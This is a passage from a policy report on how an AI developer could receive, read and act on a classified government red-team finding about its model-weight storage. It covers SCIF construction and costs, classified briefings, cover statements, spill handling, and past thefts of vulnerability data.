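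This will work less well the more foreign control there is over the parent. Special security and proxy agreements are meant to keep the parent out of the subsidiary's affairs, and the government has to approve shared staff and services. It might reasonably refuse to let an engineer who works with the secret report also work among the foreign owner's employees. For a developer like Anthropic, whose foreign shareholders appear to have little power, it would be simpler to clear the company that runs the weight storage and exclude the few people who can't qualify.

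## Secure rooms at company sites

The report is compartmented, so nobody at the developer may open it at a desk, even with a cleared company and eight cleared employees. Under Intelligence Community Directive 705, ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), people may read, discuss, store or process compartmented intelligence only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). A SCIF is a room or building that an intelligence agency has accredited for such work. The agency's head can accredit SCIFs personally or delegate this to a named accrediting official.

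### What makes a room a SCIF

The building rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). A standard wall has three layers of wallboard on studs, with sound insulation inside the wall. It runs from the true floor to the true ceiling, so nobody can climb over it above the ceiling tiles. If the company wants to leave papers out overnight and the building has no other layers of security, the wall also needs steel mesh or plywood. Large air ducts usually need bars. The room has one main door, which closes by itself and has a government-approved combination lock. Designers avoid windows, especially on the ground floor.

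Motion sensors and door switches protect the room whenever it is empty. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes, or within five if papers are left out and the building has no other layers of security. Someone cleared for compartmented intelligence then normally has an hour to arrive, check the room and reset the alarm. A developer with only eight such people will need a night rota, which may well include its storage engineer.

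Someone outside the room may faintly hear loud speech but must not be able to understand it. This standard protects against accidental overhearing, but the specification contains no claim that it defeats deliberate interception with equipment.

Computers and cables also give off faint signals from which an eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct what is on a screen. Under TEMPEST, the government's programme for controlling these signals, a certified specialist reviews the plans and decides whether the room needs foil in its walls, filters on its power lines or other protection. The specialist may not require any shielding, so *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) overstates the security of many rooms when it describes a properly built SCIF as immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping. Standard foil-lined walls also fall well short of the NSA's shielding specification, which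 requires a six-sided enclosure with special doors and filters, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*.

Personal phones, smart watches and laptops normally stay outside the secure room. The accrediting official can approve a company-owned device for official work if someone first reduces the risk it poses, for example by disabling its radio. Hearing aids and other medical devices go through a separate review.

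### Closed areas and temporary rooms

Most secure rooms at American companies are not SCIFs. The private sector has over ten thousand secure areas, according to Fisher, and the most common type is the open storage area, which holds ordinary classified material. The manual in the eCFR has a similar category, the closed area, for material too large or awkward to lock in an approved safe.

| Room | Permitted use | Overnight storage | Construction | Who approves it |
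|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed or open storage area | Ordinary classified material | Yes | Strong walls, heavy door, lock and alarm | DCSA, though companies can now approve their own open storage areas |
| SCIF | Compartmented intelligence | Yes | As described above | Accrediting official |
| Secure working area | Compartmented intelligence | No | Much the same as a SCIF | Accrediting official |
| Temporary secure working area | Compartmented intelligence for under 40 hours a month, for up to a year | No | Nothing special, apart from sound protection if people will talk there | Accrediting official |
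| Temporary SCIF | Emergencies and military operations, including in trucks and trailers | Yes, normally in approved safes | Depends on the structure | Accrediting official, normally for up to a year |

Companies have been able to approve their own open storage areas since January 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). This would help a developer with a Secret finding that isn't in a compartment, but not with the report in the example.

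A temporary secure working area looks like the best fit for a single test. If the developer's engineers need 20 three-hour sessions spread over two months, they would use the room for 30 hours a month, which is under the limit. An agency officer would have to bring the report and take it away each time. Between sessions, only people with at least a Secret clearance could enter, so the company couldn't use the room for ordinary meetings.

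### From sponsor to accreditation

A permanent SCIF takes much longer. The company needs its facility clearance and a government sponsor, and then the work goes roughly as follows.

1. The company completes ODNI's *SCIF Pre-Construction Checklist*, from which the accrediting official works out the minimum security the room needs.
2. A site security manager writes a plan for keeping the building work secure, and the TEMPEST specialist reviews the drawings. The official must approve the security plan before the company awards a construction contract.
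3. An American firm builds the room, preferably with American citizens. Permanent residents can work on it under extra safeguards.
4. Testers check the soundproofing and the alarm. For the motion sensors, someone walks around the room four steps at a time, and the alarm must go off in at least three of every four attempts.
5. The official reviews the paperwork, inspects the room and accredits it.

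Any classified computer in the room needs its own authorisation. DCSA was taking 64 days on average to authorise the systems it oversees, but a computer for compartmented intelligence would need an intelligence agency's approval instead. A developer that reads the report on paper does not need computer authorisation.

Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) allows 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. That may be optimistic, because industry representatives told the advisory committee in March 2026 that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months, and *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) gives the same range for accreditation alone. Soundproof doors and power filters can take up to a year to arrive, according to Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF*. In the experience of Adamo Security, which builds these rooms,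 even the smallest project rarely takes less than six months.

The standard is also about to change. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence told companies to upgrade their SCIFs to meet current requirements by the end of 2028. A memo of 4 May 2026 withdrew the upgrade plans tied to that date, but Cushman & Wakefield expect a stricter version of the specification that may apply to existing rooms. Stolley and colleagues warn that adding shielding to an old room can cost more than rebuilding it. A developer that builds now should ask its sponsor about shielding before the walls go up, even if the current rules don't require it.

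### What a small room costs

Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts the cost of a large SCIF at about $500 per square foot, and that of a small or complicated one often at more than $1,000. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives early 2025 figures of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Strategic Solutions Unlimited, a contractor, explains that small rooms cost more per square foot because the door, alarm and project management cost about the same whatever the room's size.

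At $1,000 per square foot, construction would cost $300,000 if the developer converted 300 square feet of an office it already rents. That is enough space for a table, a safe and two workstations. Precision Federal, a vendor, estimates $250,000 to $750,000 for a room of about this kind and $50,000 to $150,000 a year to maintain and monitor it.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $250,000 | $300,000 | $750,000 |
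| Running costs for three years | $150,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |

The cost could be even higher. Roeder (2026), in *What are SCIFs and why is construction booming in Northern Virginia?*, reports minimums of $1.5 million. The Department of Homeland Security's *Buildout of SCIF* (2025) estimated that a single government project would cost $6 million to $8 million and take two years.

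With one test a year and 60 hours of sessions after each, the developer would use the room for 180 hours in three years. At the middle estimate, the room would cost about $3,300 per hour of use. Travelling is cheaper. If four engineers each spend two hours travelling for every session, and their time costs $300 an hour each, the travel time for 20 sessions costs $48,000 per test, or $144,000 over three years. Flying them across the country at $4,000 each per trip would cost about $80,000 per test if each trip covered four sessions.

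The case for a permanent room is therefore that it saves time. An engineer with a question can check the report the same day instead of waiting for the next trip. For a company whose model weights are exposed, saving a few days could easily be worth $600,000. But the room can't save time on a report that arrives before it is built.

### Reading the report somewhere else

The delays below for rooms that already exist are rough estimates, and they assume that the readers have their clearances.

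| Place | Delay before the first session | Cost to the developer | Who controls the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testing agency's building | Days | Travel and working time | The agency |
| An FBI field office | Days or weeks, if the FBI and the testing agency agree | Usually less travel | The FBI, whose own cases come first |
| A shared commercial facility | Weeks or months | Rent | The operator and its other tenants |
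| A defence contractor's room | Weeks or months | Whatever the two companies negotiate | The contractor |
| A government mobile unit | Unknown | Unknown | The Department of War |
| A temporary secure working area at the office | Probably weeks or months | Soundproofing, a lock and perhaps an alarm | The developer and the officer who brings the report |
| The developer's own SCIF | 12 to 24 months or longer | About $600,000 over three years | The developer |

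Under Directive 705, intelligence agencies should be able to use one another's SCIFs if the room needed no waiver from the standard, so an NSA report could be kept in another agency's SCIF. The agencies still need an agreement about sharing the room.

Sharing is harder when the report is in a compartment that the room's other users haven't been read in to. The specification addresses this with separate areas inside a SCIF. If the area is only for reading and discussion, the officer has to take the report away afterwards. If the report stays there, everyone who can enter freely must have been read in to every compartment kept there. A busy shared facility is therefore a reasonable place to meet but a poor place to store a report between visits.

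Borrowing a contractor's secure room also has a commercial drawback. Google and Amazon both do classified work and sell AI models, so a rival developer might not want their staff to know how often its security engineers visit. The developer would be more comfortable borrowing a room from a traditional defence company.

### Official efforts to provide shared rooms

Companies have complained for years about access to these rooms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* cites a survey, published in January 2024, in which 44% of more than 800 defence and commercial businesses ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. Congress endorsed shared facilities in defence and intelligence laws for fiscal years 2018 and 2022, but with "little measurable progress".

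Congress tried again in section 874 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which requires a pilot programme for shared classified facilities. By March 2026 DCSA had a new computer system for such sites that stores no data on the premises, and one Pentagon official predicted that shared services would resolve up to 70% of the problems identified in a recent study of industrial security. But according to Reed Smith's *Navigating the FY 2025 NDAA impact on US government contracting*, the pilot is for small businesses and universities, and the leading AI developers are neither.

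In September 2026 the Department of War announced the Secure Space Network, with plans for about 50 mobile SCIFs (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies*). According to Executive Gov, the mobile SCIFs will be located at military bases and at centres that help businesses sell to the government, supplemented by fixed rooms. A week later, Nooks (2026), a company that provides shared classified space, announced a four-year contract with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit to expand nationwide.

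Some of the other efforts are tiny. FedOps, a site that republishes federal notices, lists a call for prototype projects to provide accredited SCIF space, with a total budget of at most $2 million. At Precision Federal's prices, that would pay for two to eight small rooms. There is no good public figure for how many companies have gained access to a room through any of these programmes, or how much time it saved them.

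Sharing a red-team finding may also fall outside the programmes' purpose. Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) describe the mobile network in *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* as a way to remove barriers to classified contracting. A developer that wants to borrow a unit to repair its own network would need the department to interpret that purpose more broadly.

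### Rooms at AI and cloud companies

As of early December 2026, no public account identifies an accredited SCIF at the offices of a leading AI developer. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the government doesn't publish its inventory of SCIFs and a company has little reason to disclose a facility that spies could target.

The evidence is better for cloud companies. Amazon has run a Top Secret cloud for American intelligence agencies since 2014, and its data centres must have accredited space if they hold compartmented intelligence. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that Amazon launched a service for defence companies in June 2026. That service is for Secret work, as its name suggests, so the developer couldn't put the example's Top Secret report on it. A data centre is also very different from a room where engineers can sit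 and talk.

Agreements to supply AI models reveal even less about secure rooms at company sites. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reported in May that the Pentagon would allow AI from companies including Nvidia, Google and SpaceX into its classified networks, which belong to the government rather than the companies.

Constantin describes OpenAI's "tented spaces" as walled-off parts of the company's offices, and also mentions turnstiles and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. The companies use these measures to protect their own secrets. However good the locks are, nobody may read a compartmented report in these spaces unless an intelligence agency has also accredited them.

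Controlled entrances and alarmed offices around a SCIF could make it cheaper to build. The accrediting official can give credit for them, which may remove the need for steel mesh in the walls and give guards 15 minutes to respond instead of five. A developer that already has a restricted floor should put the SCIF in the middle of it.

### What the room changes for the engineers

The report is inside the room, but the logs, code and dashboards that the engineers need are outside. An engineer can easily remember the name copy-07 on the walk back to her desk, but she can't reliably remember forty connection times or a long list of permissions. She may take details out of the room, in notes or in memory, only if the agency has agreed that they are unclassified.

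Bringing company data into the room is easier than taking data out. An engineer can copy gateway logs onto a disc, and the room's security staff can check it for malware and load it onto a classified computer. The disc usually has to stay, because a disc that has been in a classified machine counts as classified unless someone can show that the machine couldn't write to it. The engineer should copy every gateway's logs for the whole test week, because a request for ten minutes of one gateway's records would reveal where to look to the uncleared colleague who runs the logging system.

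Before a file leaves the room, a trained reviewer must check it against the agency's classification guide and look for hidden text or data left over from earlier drafts. This is quick for a short plain-text file and slow for a spreadsheet or a diagram. The agency and the developer can agree before the test on a form with a few fixed fields, such as the account, the permission to remove and the result the repair should produce, so that the reviewer can read every character. If the guide doesn't settle whether a fact is classified, the repair has to wait until the agency decides.

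A developer with its own SCIF could, with the accrediting official's approval, run a cable from its ordinary network to a terminal in the room, so that an engineer could read the report beside her own dashboards. The specification allows unclassified computers inside, with safeguards such as disconnecting any camera when it isn't in use. The engineer would have to be careful with searches, since the company's systems record them and her colleagues can read the records. Downloading a full week of logs and searching them on the terminal would avoid most of that risk, provided the terminal doesn't send its search history back. A borrowed room probably won't be connected to the developer's network, so engineers who travel to read the report will have to guess beforehand which logs to bring.

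## Holding a classified briefing and turning it into repairs

Once the right people are in a secure room, an agency can brief them in person as well as let them read the report. They can then ask questions, and an official can check their notes before they leave. At least twice, American officials have briefed company executives who had no clearances, and one of those briefings led to publicly known repairs.

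### The satellite companies in 2022

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian military hackers knocked much of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite internet network offline. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview*, malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine appeared at about 03:02 UTC, and the company later shipped tens of thousands of replacement modems. American intelligence officials feared for other satellite operators and arranged a classified briefing for those companies' executives.

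Via Satellite, a trade magazine, reported that Stacey Dixon, the principal deputy director of national intelligence, led the effort, and that the briefers included the FBI and the National Air and Space Intelligence Center. The Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Space-ISAC), an industry group that circulates threat warnings, helped arrange the meeting. A "significant number" of its members attended through one-time read-ins, and they didn't need government contracts. Space-ISAC's director described the briefing at a conference on 13 May, so the agencies had organised it within eleven weeks of the attack.

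State election officials had received read-ins in 2018 and technology executives in 2010, so Kevin Coggins, a Space-ISAC board member, was wrong to call these ones unprecedented. Nobody at the conference described a repair that a company had made because of the briefing, and the director declined to discuss specifics. The case is therefore good evidence that agencies can admit many uncleared people to a classified briefing within weeks, but not that those people could use what they heard.

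Niv David, a cybersecurity director at Ericsson, objected from the audience: "If it's classified, it isn't sharing, sorry." The malware used against Viasat could attack many kinds of device, so the possible victims far outnumbered the people in the room. Reim's *Viasat Shares Russia Hack Data Via USSF Commercial Integration Cell* reports that Viasat gave competitors details of the attack by another route, a Space Force group for commercial operators. David's objection applies fully to a flawed gateway that other companies also use, but it matters less for a forgotten account at one developer.

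Later briefings suggest that officials and companies thought the idea was worth repeating. The White House's *Readout of Space Systems Cybersecurity Executive Forum* (2023) describes another threat briefing for space executives. By 2025 an industry conference was offering a Top Secret, compartmented programme that also included engineers, according to Space Security Sentinel (2025).

### The firmware briefing of 2010

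The Enduring Security Framework is a partnership in which the NSA and other agencies work with technology and defence companies on threats that no single company could handle. Chief executives received one-day Top Secret clearances to attend a secret session it held in spring 2010. Officials told them, "We can turn your computer into a brick," according to the NPR story *Cyber Briefings Scare the Bejeezus Out of CEOs* (GBH, 2012). An attacker could do this by corrupting a computer's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware.

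Computer manufacturers already knew about the design flaw but hadn't realised that an attacker could use it to destroy a machine. After the briefing, they reconfigured their computers to remove it. The secret information therefore made the repair seem more urgent, and engineers could do the work without knowing what the NSA's own weapons could do.

The repair took about two years. According to a history published by the Enduring Security Framework (2024), work on security requirements for the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer, ran from September 2010 to June 2011. In emails about the next project, which the NSA later released (Schmidt and Alexander, 2012), NSA director Keith Alexander told Google's Eric Schmidt in June 2012 that Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft had finished securing the BIOS on business computers over the previous 18 months.

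By then the framework had changed the order of events. Technical staff, mainly from Google, Apple and Microsoft, first agreed on security principles for mobile devices. Alexander then invited chief executives to a four-hour classified meeting to explain the threats and ask them to commit their companies to the work. This order seems better because the executives had a definite plan to approve. Schmidt couldn't attend because he expected to be on the other side of the country. When an executive can't attend, a red team should ask for a deputy with the same authority to spend money.

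Outsiders can't judge whether the BIOS threat deserved its priority. The framework's first chief, Anne Neuberger, wrote that the work had protected millions of machines against "an imminent threat". But when another NSA official described a BIOS plot in a television interview, security experts said nobody could verify the claim, according to InformationWeek's *NSA's Malware Heroics Questioned By Security Experts*. One of them, Dan Kaminsky, thought such an attack was possible but said nobody knew whether this one had happened. Uncleared engineers at an AI developer would have the same doubt about any repair their security chief couldn't explain.

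### A procedure for a red-team briefing

In the example, the developer can use the tearline to disable copy-07 and require the storage to check each login. The developer needs a briefing to learn that the gateway has failed and to decide whether to cut the connection behind the gateway. The following procedure would suit that briefing.

1. Choose attendees who can authorise the repair and attendees who can carry it out. Here they are the cleared executive, engineers and log analyst. The executive should get authority over the money before the meeting.
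2. Agree in writing what they may say outside: whether the meeting took place, which agency held it, which systems need work and how urgent the work is.
3. Brief the weakness, then the evidence, then the priority. Background on foreign spies can come last. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector* (2018) found that companies often consider classified threat information irrelevant, because the attackers it describes may be targeting the government instead of them.
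4. Write the unclassified repair instructions in the room, and have an official with the authority to release them check every sentence before anyone leaves.
5. Name a contact for later questions, with an ordinary telephone number for unclassified ones and a secure way to ask the rest.
6. Set a date for the retest.

The fourth step depends on having an official at the briefing who can approve a downgraded version of the findings. Defense One's *US intelligence agencies seek closer partnerships with private sector* (2024) reports that intelligence agencies were training a team to downgrade classified information for companies, and a member of such a team could attend. Without such an official, the engineers may leave with nothing in writing and wait weeks for text that could have been approved in an hour.

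The instructions for the gateway might look like this:

> By 1 June, remove every connection between the office network and the weight storage. Staff who need the storage will use dedicated computers on a separate network. Until then, close the existing connection outside working hours, and have an analyst watch it whenever it is open. To test the change, trace every physical and virtual connection out of the storage and confirm that none leads to the office network. Then try to reach the storage from an office computer with an administrator's login, and confirm that the attempt fails.

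The text contains no claim that the gateway is faulty, and many careful companies separate their networks this way. It also keeps the engineers from choosing a cheaper repair that would depend on the gateway.

A single meeting won't answer every question, because some problems appear only when work begins. The storage engineer may discover that a safety-monitoring program needs the connection she is supposed to remove, and she'll have to ask the agency whether any exception is acceptable. *Actionable Cyber Intelligence* (2023), by NIAC, a council that advises the President on infrastructure, describes the council's earlier proposal for a centre where government analysts and cleared company experts would work together. For one test, a weekly secure call would probably be enough.

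### Ordering costly work without giving the reason

The security chief now has to ask the network team for two months of work, ask researchers to be patient with slower access to the weights, and explain the cost to the board. Coggins compared the problem to a neighbourhood watch that can advise people to fit a deadlock but can't tell them about the burglar.

An earlier government programme suggests that people are slow to accept protection they can't examine. Under Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, begun in 2012, security firms used classified information to block malicious traffic for their clients. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that few clients joined, partly because they couldn't know what the firms had blocked or why. Unlike those clients, a developer's engineers can't refuse an order to make a repair, but they can still give the work to their least busy colleague.

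#### A cover statement

The agency can approve a short explanation at the briefing, which everyone who attended then uses.

| Statement | Is it true? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| "An intruder on the office network might reach the weights. This change removes the path." | Yes | Gives engineers a reason they can check, but little sense of urgency |
| "I've seen evidence that I can't share, and I consider this urgent." | Yes | Conveys the urgency, but colleagues may guess that the government is involved |
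| "Our insurer insists on it." | No | Works until somebody calls the insurer |

The first two statements work best together. The false one is dangerous because engineers who believe it will build whatever they think an insurer would inspect. If the lie reaches the board or investors, it could also create legal trouble that the original finding would not have.

Even when a cleared manager truthfully says "I can't tell you why", people have to trust one person's judgement, and a manager could misuse the same phrase to win an ordinary argument. Before the test, the board should therefore limit unexplained spending and require a second cleared person to approve each order. A director who has the necessary clearance and has been read in can review the reasons afterwards.

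#### A general hardening programme

The security chief could instead include the repair in a wider programme of improvements. Public guidance often supports the same work. NIST, for example, has published guidelines for preventing unauthorised changes to BIOS firmware, and a manufacturer could have followed them without hearing anything secret. No public evidence connects those guidelines to the 2010 briefing.

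Including the secret repair in a wider programme of improvements is honest as long as each improvement is worth making for the reason given. It becomes deceptive, and expensive, if the company adds pointless projects to hide the one that matters. A budget committee could also cut the programme by a third and remove the secret repair along with two others, so cleared staff need the power to decide the order of work. ODNI describes similar monthly briefings at the Secret level, which help cleared staff at infrastructure companies set priorities by giving them the context behind recent cybersecurity alerts, while their uncleared colleagues can read only the alerts.

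If a programme begins the week after a visit from the NSA, people will connect the two. The developer should start it before the test and leave some of its budget unassigned.

#### A search that finds the weakness again

The company's staff can freely discuss a weakness they find themselves. A thorough review of service accounts should find copy-07, but a search is much less likely to find the gateway's flaw, which the manufacturer's own engineers may have missed for years.

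A cleared employee who learns of a flaw in the briefing will be tempted to steer the search toward it. If that happens, recording the result as an independent discovery would be false. The company can avoid this by planning its searches before the briefing and letting uncleared staff run them. It still needs another way to order the repair if the staff don't find the flaw.

### Signs that the repair is failing

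Uncleared engineers who hear only that somebody might steal the weights may spend a month on the wrong defence, and their work can look like progress. A cleared engineer should compare their design with the finding before they start building. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by Congress's auditors on American weapons, describes a test in which operators noticed the testers and tried to block them, but the testers easily got around the block.

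Staff can overrule a repair's priority by delaying it. A product manager may postpone a network change twice for reasons that seem sensible to anyone who hasn't heard the briefing. The company should require the cleared executive's approval for any delay, however small.

Accidental disclosure often begins with a comment meant to help, such as an engineer adding "this is the gateway problem from Tuesday's meeting" to a repair ticket. A cleared security officer should read the tickets regularly. An automatic search for forbidden words would be a poor substitute, since the word list might itself reveal the secret.

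The best evidence on retesting also comes from the GAO report. One test team found that only 1 of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment had been corrected, and used the same weaknesses to take control of the system again. Officials said they had identified a solution but hadn't put it in place, which they blamed on a contractor's error. Another team exploited ten weaknesses that earlier assessments had identified. Secrecy may not have caused either failure, but both show that identifying a solution doesn't prove that anyone has carried it out.

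In its 2020 *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components*, the Defense Department's inspector general recommended that the head of US Southern Command rank every unrepaired weakness that red teams had identified, fix the most dangerous immediately and put the rest in an approved plan. The inspector general's public page lists the recommendation as open. A developer could adopt the same rule and close a finding only after the repair passes a retest.

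The company's engineers should run the unclassified test in their instructions, and the red team should return to repeat the original attack, since only it has the tool. That attack might fail only because the gateway's manufacturer had changed its software, and the next update might let an intruder in again, so the team should also start from the storage side of the gateway. Another test some months later would show whether anyone had reconnected the networks for convenience.

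People who don't know why a repair was made can undo it, even if it worked. Experts told GAO that designers still put flawed designs into new weapons when they don't know that the same designs caused weaknesses elsewhere. Likewise, the architects of the developer's next data centre could connect its offices to its weight storage. The developer should turn the repair into a written design rule for every new site.

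### When classified information spills

If the network engineer types into a ticket that the testers got through the gateway with an undisclosed tool, the system emails the ticket to nine colleagues and saves it in that night's backup. An AI assistant may also read it to write a summary. This is called a spill. The eCFR manual defines any unauthorised disclosure of classified information as a "compromise", so this counts as one even if no spy ever sees the ticket.

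The engineer should call the company's security officer at once and give the ticket number without repeating the ticket's contents. Deleting the ticket would leave the other copies in place and might destroy the record of who opened it. Forwarding it as a warning would create another copy.

The Committee on National Security Systems' *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008) sets out what the government should do after a spill. It also covers private computers, and if the company has no relevant contract, the agency must still ensure an investigation and follow the other steps "to the extent practical". Officials first establish whether a spill has happened and, if so, contain it. A team that includes the information's owner then works out what spilled, who had access and where every copy went.

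The team must also ask whether the information was properly classified and whether further investigation would increase the damage. For example, an administrator who gets an urgent order to remove one ticket from every backup will want to know what was in it.

The clean-up can range from deleting a file to wiping a disk or surrendering it to the government. The choice depends partly on the information's sensitivity, the cost and the effect on the company's work. Any earlier agreement between the two organisations may also affect the choice, so the testing agreement should settle who pays, who may examine the company's systems and what happens to a disk that also holds customers' data. If the developer trains models on its internal documents, its staff should check that the ticket hasn't entered a training dataset, because removing a fact from a trained model is much harder than deleting a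 file.

C4ISRNET's *Why agencies need to prevent a classified spillage* (2020) quotes the Pentagon inspector general on a spill that neither the agency nor its contractor dealt with, which left classified information unprotected on a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years. Fear of punishment makes such neglect more likely, since an engineer who expects to lose her clearance may quietly delete the ticket instead of reporting the spill. The company can't promise leniency on the government's behalf, but it can promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake.

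An outside researcher may also publish the gateway's flaw, and the cleared engineers still couldn't confirm that it was the one they heard about. Robert Knake, a former White House cybersecurity official, described a similar position in *Why I Have Nothing to Say About the NSA Leak*, written after somebody leaked an NSA report on Russian election interference. His clearance kept him from reading the report, so he would have known more about it without one. The developer should therefore let uncleared engineers lead the response to the publication, since they can discuss the flaw with the manufacturer and with one another.

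## Keeping the findings from being stolen

Spies and criminals look for records of unrepaired weaknesses. An intruder in a large company's network normally has to search for a way to the valuable data, and each wrong attempt may set off an alarm. A thief who had the finding in the example could skip the search, and would know that the testers had used copy-07 without setting off an alarm. With a full set of findings, the thief would also know what to try first, because security teams rank weaknesses by severity to plan their repairs.

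A finding is most useful to a thief when the red team first writes it down, and it becomes less useful with each repair. The dangerous period therefore runs from the first notes to the last retest. The findings keep a little value after that, because a map of the network and a record of the company's typical mistakes could help an intruder years later.

### What thieves have taken from companies

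The best figures on how stolen findings lose their value as the flaws are fixed come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. An attacker got into its private bug tracker with a privileged user's password, which the user had apparently reused on another site that was hacked. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) reports that the attacker read 185 non-public entries, 53 of which described severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those flaws in the released browser. It fixed two of the other ten in less than a week, but the slowest fix took 335 days.

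Somebody used one of those ten flaws to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site. Mozilla knew of no attacks with the other nine. About four-fifths of the severe flaws were already useless to the attacker when they were stolen, but one unfixed flaw, which Mozilla fixed within 36 days, was enough for an attack. The attacker had been reading the tracker since at least September 2014, and perhaps for a year before that.

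Microsoft's loss was potentially much worse. In 2013 a skilled hacking group broke into the company's secret database of flaws in its own software, including critical, unfixed flaws in Windows. Five former employees described the theft in *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack in 2013* (Menn, 2017). They thought Microsoft had probably fixed the flaws within months. The company later studied break-ins at other organisations from around then and found no evidence that the hackers had used what they stole. Three of the five said the study had too little data to be conclusive. Their doubt is reasonable, because a victim often can't tell which flaw an intruder used, let alone how the intruder learned of it.

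F5, a more recent victim, makes BIG-IP, the same general kind of product as the gateway in the example. This equipment manages and protects the traffic between users and a company's applications. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025) reported that state-backed hackers had taken part of the BIG-IP source code, information about undisclosed flaws that F5's engineers were working on, and details of how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment. The files came from the company's development systems and from a platform where engineers share knowledge. A security team might easily store a red-team finding in either place.

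F5 learned of the intrusion on 9 August 2025 and announced it 67 days later, after the Justice Department had approved a delay. It released software updates the same day. As far as F5 knew, none of the undisclosed flaws was critical or had been used in an attack. American officials were more worried. In an emergency directive quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), CISA called the hackers an imminent threat to federal networks, partly because they could search the stolen code for more flaws. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) took its headline from a senior official's warning.

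One of the flaws that F5 patched that October proved far more serious than its engineers had thought. They had believed an attacker could use it only to knock equipment offline, and New Zealand's NCSC's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026) gives its original severity score as 7.5 out of 10. In March 2026 F5 raised the score to 9.8, because an outsider could use the flaw to run commands on the equipment, and attackers were already doing so. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reports that the October patch worked, and doesn't link the attacks to the theft. Even without a link, the case suggests that companies shouldn't reserve strict protection for the findings they rate as critical, since the ratings may be wrong.

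FireEye, a security company, lost its red team's tools rather than its findings. FireEye (2020) blamed a state-sponsored group for the theft. The company published hundreds of ways to detect or block the tools and listed the flaws that users needed to patch. Neither FireEye nor CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) reported any malicious use at the time. Publication was a good response for FireEye because the tools used known methods and didn't rely on any undisclosed flaw. An agency that lost the gateway tool in the example would have a harder choice, because a useful warning would reveal the flaw.

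### The suspected leak before the SharePoint attacks

A finding can also leak through someone who was meant to have it. The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives partner security companies details of flaws shortly before the patches come out, so they can prepare protection for their customers. In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest. Partners received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Attacks began on 7 July, a day before Microsoft released its first patch.

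That patch didn't fully fix the problem, so Microsoft had to issue emergency patches. The victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons. Tenable's *CVE-2025-53770* says Microsoft attributed attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third China-based group that also spread ransomware.

The dates make a leak plausible but don't prove one. The attackers could have found the flaw themselves, or learned something from the contest. Microsoft had reason to suspect a leak, though, because it had expelled a Chinese partner from the programme in 2012 for leaking attack code. At least a dozen Chinese companies were still in the programme in 2025, according to Cyber Security News.

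In August 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it had reduced some Chinese companies' access, a change that Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* dates to July. Partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government now get a general written description instead of working code that demonstrates the attack (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*).

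An AI developer can apply the same rule to its suppliers. A supplier can usually fix a fault using a description of it and a test to check the fix, without a working attack. The developer should also ask where the supplier's engineers are located, since some may be legally required to pass on what they learn.

### Thefts from government

The developer can't protect the agency's copy of the finding, and even the NSA has lost secrets. In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. De Tomas Colatin, in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, notes reports that somebody had stolen the material in 2013. It was still dangerous despite its age, because people adapted one old tool to work against newer Cisco software.

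The group published EternalBlue, the Windows tool, in April 2017. By 25 April, more than 200,000 computers were reportedly infected with DoublePulsar, a hidden back door also leaked from the NSA (mnemonic, 2017). On 12 May, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread and disrupted British hospitals. *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) quotes an estimate that North Korea and Russia did more than $10 billion in damage with the NSA's tools. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so much of the harm fell on organisations that hadn't installed it. A flaw in a widely used product stays dangerous until its users install the fix, whereas a developer can disable copy-07 without anyone else's help.

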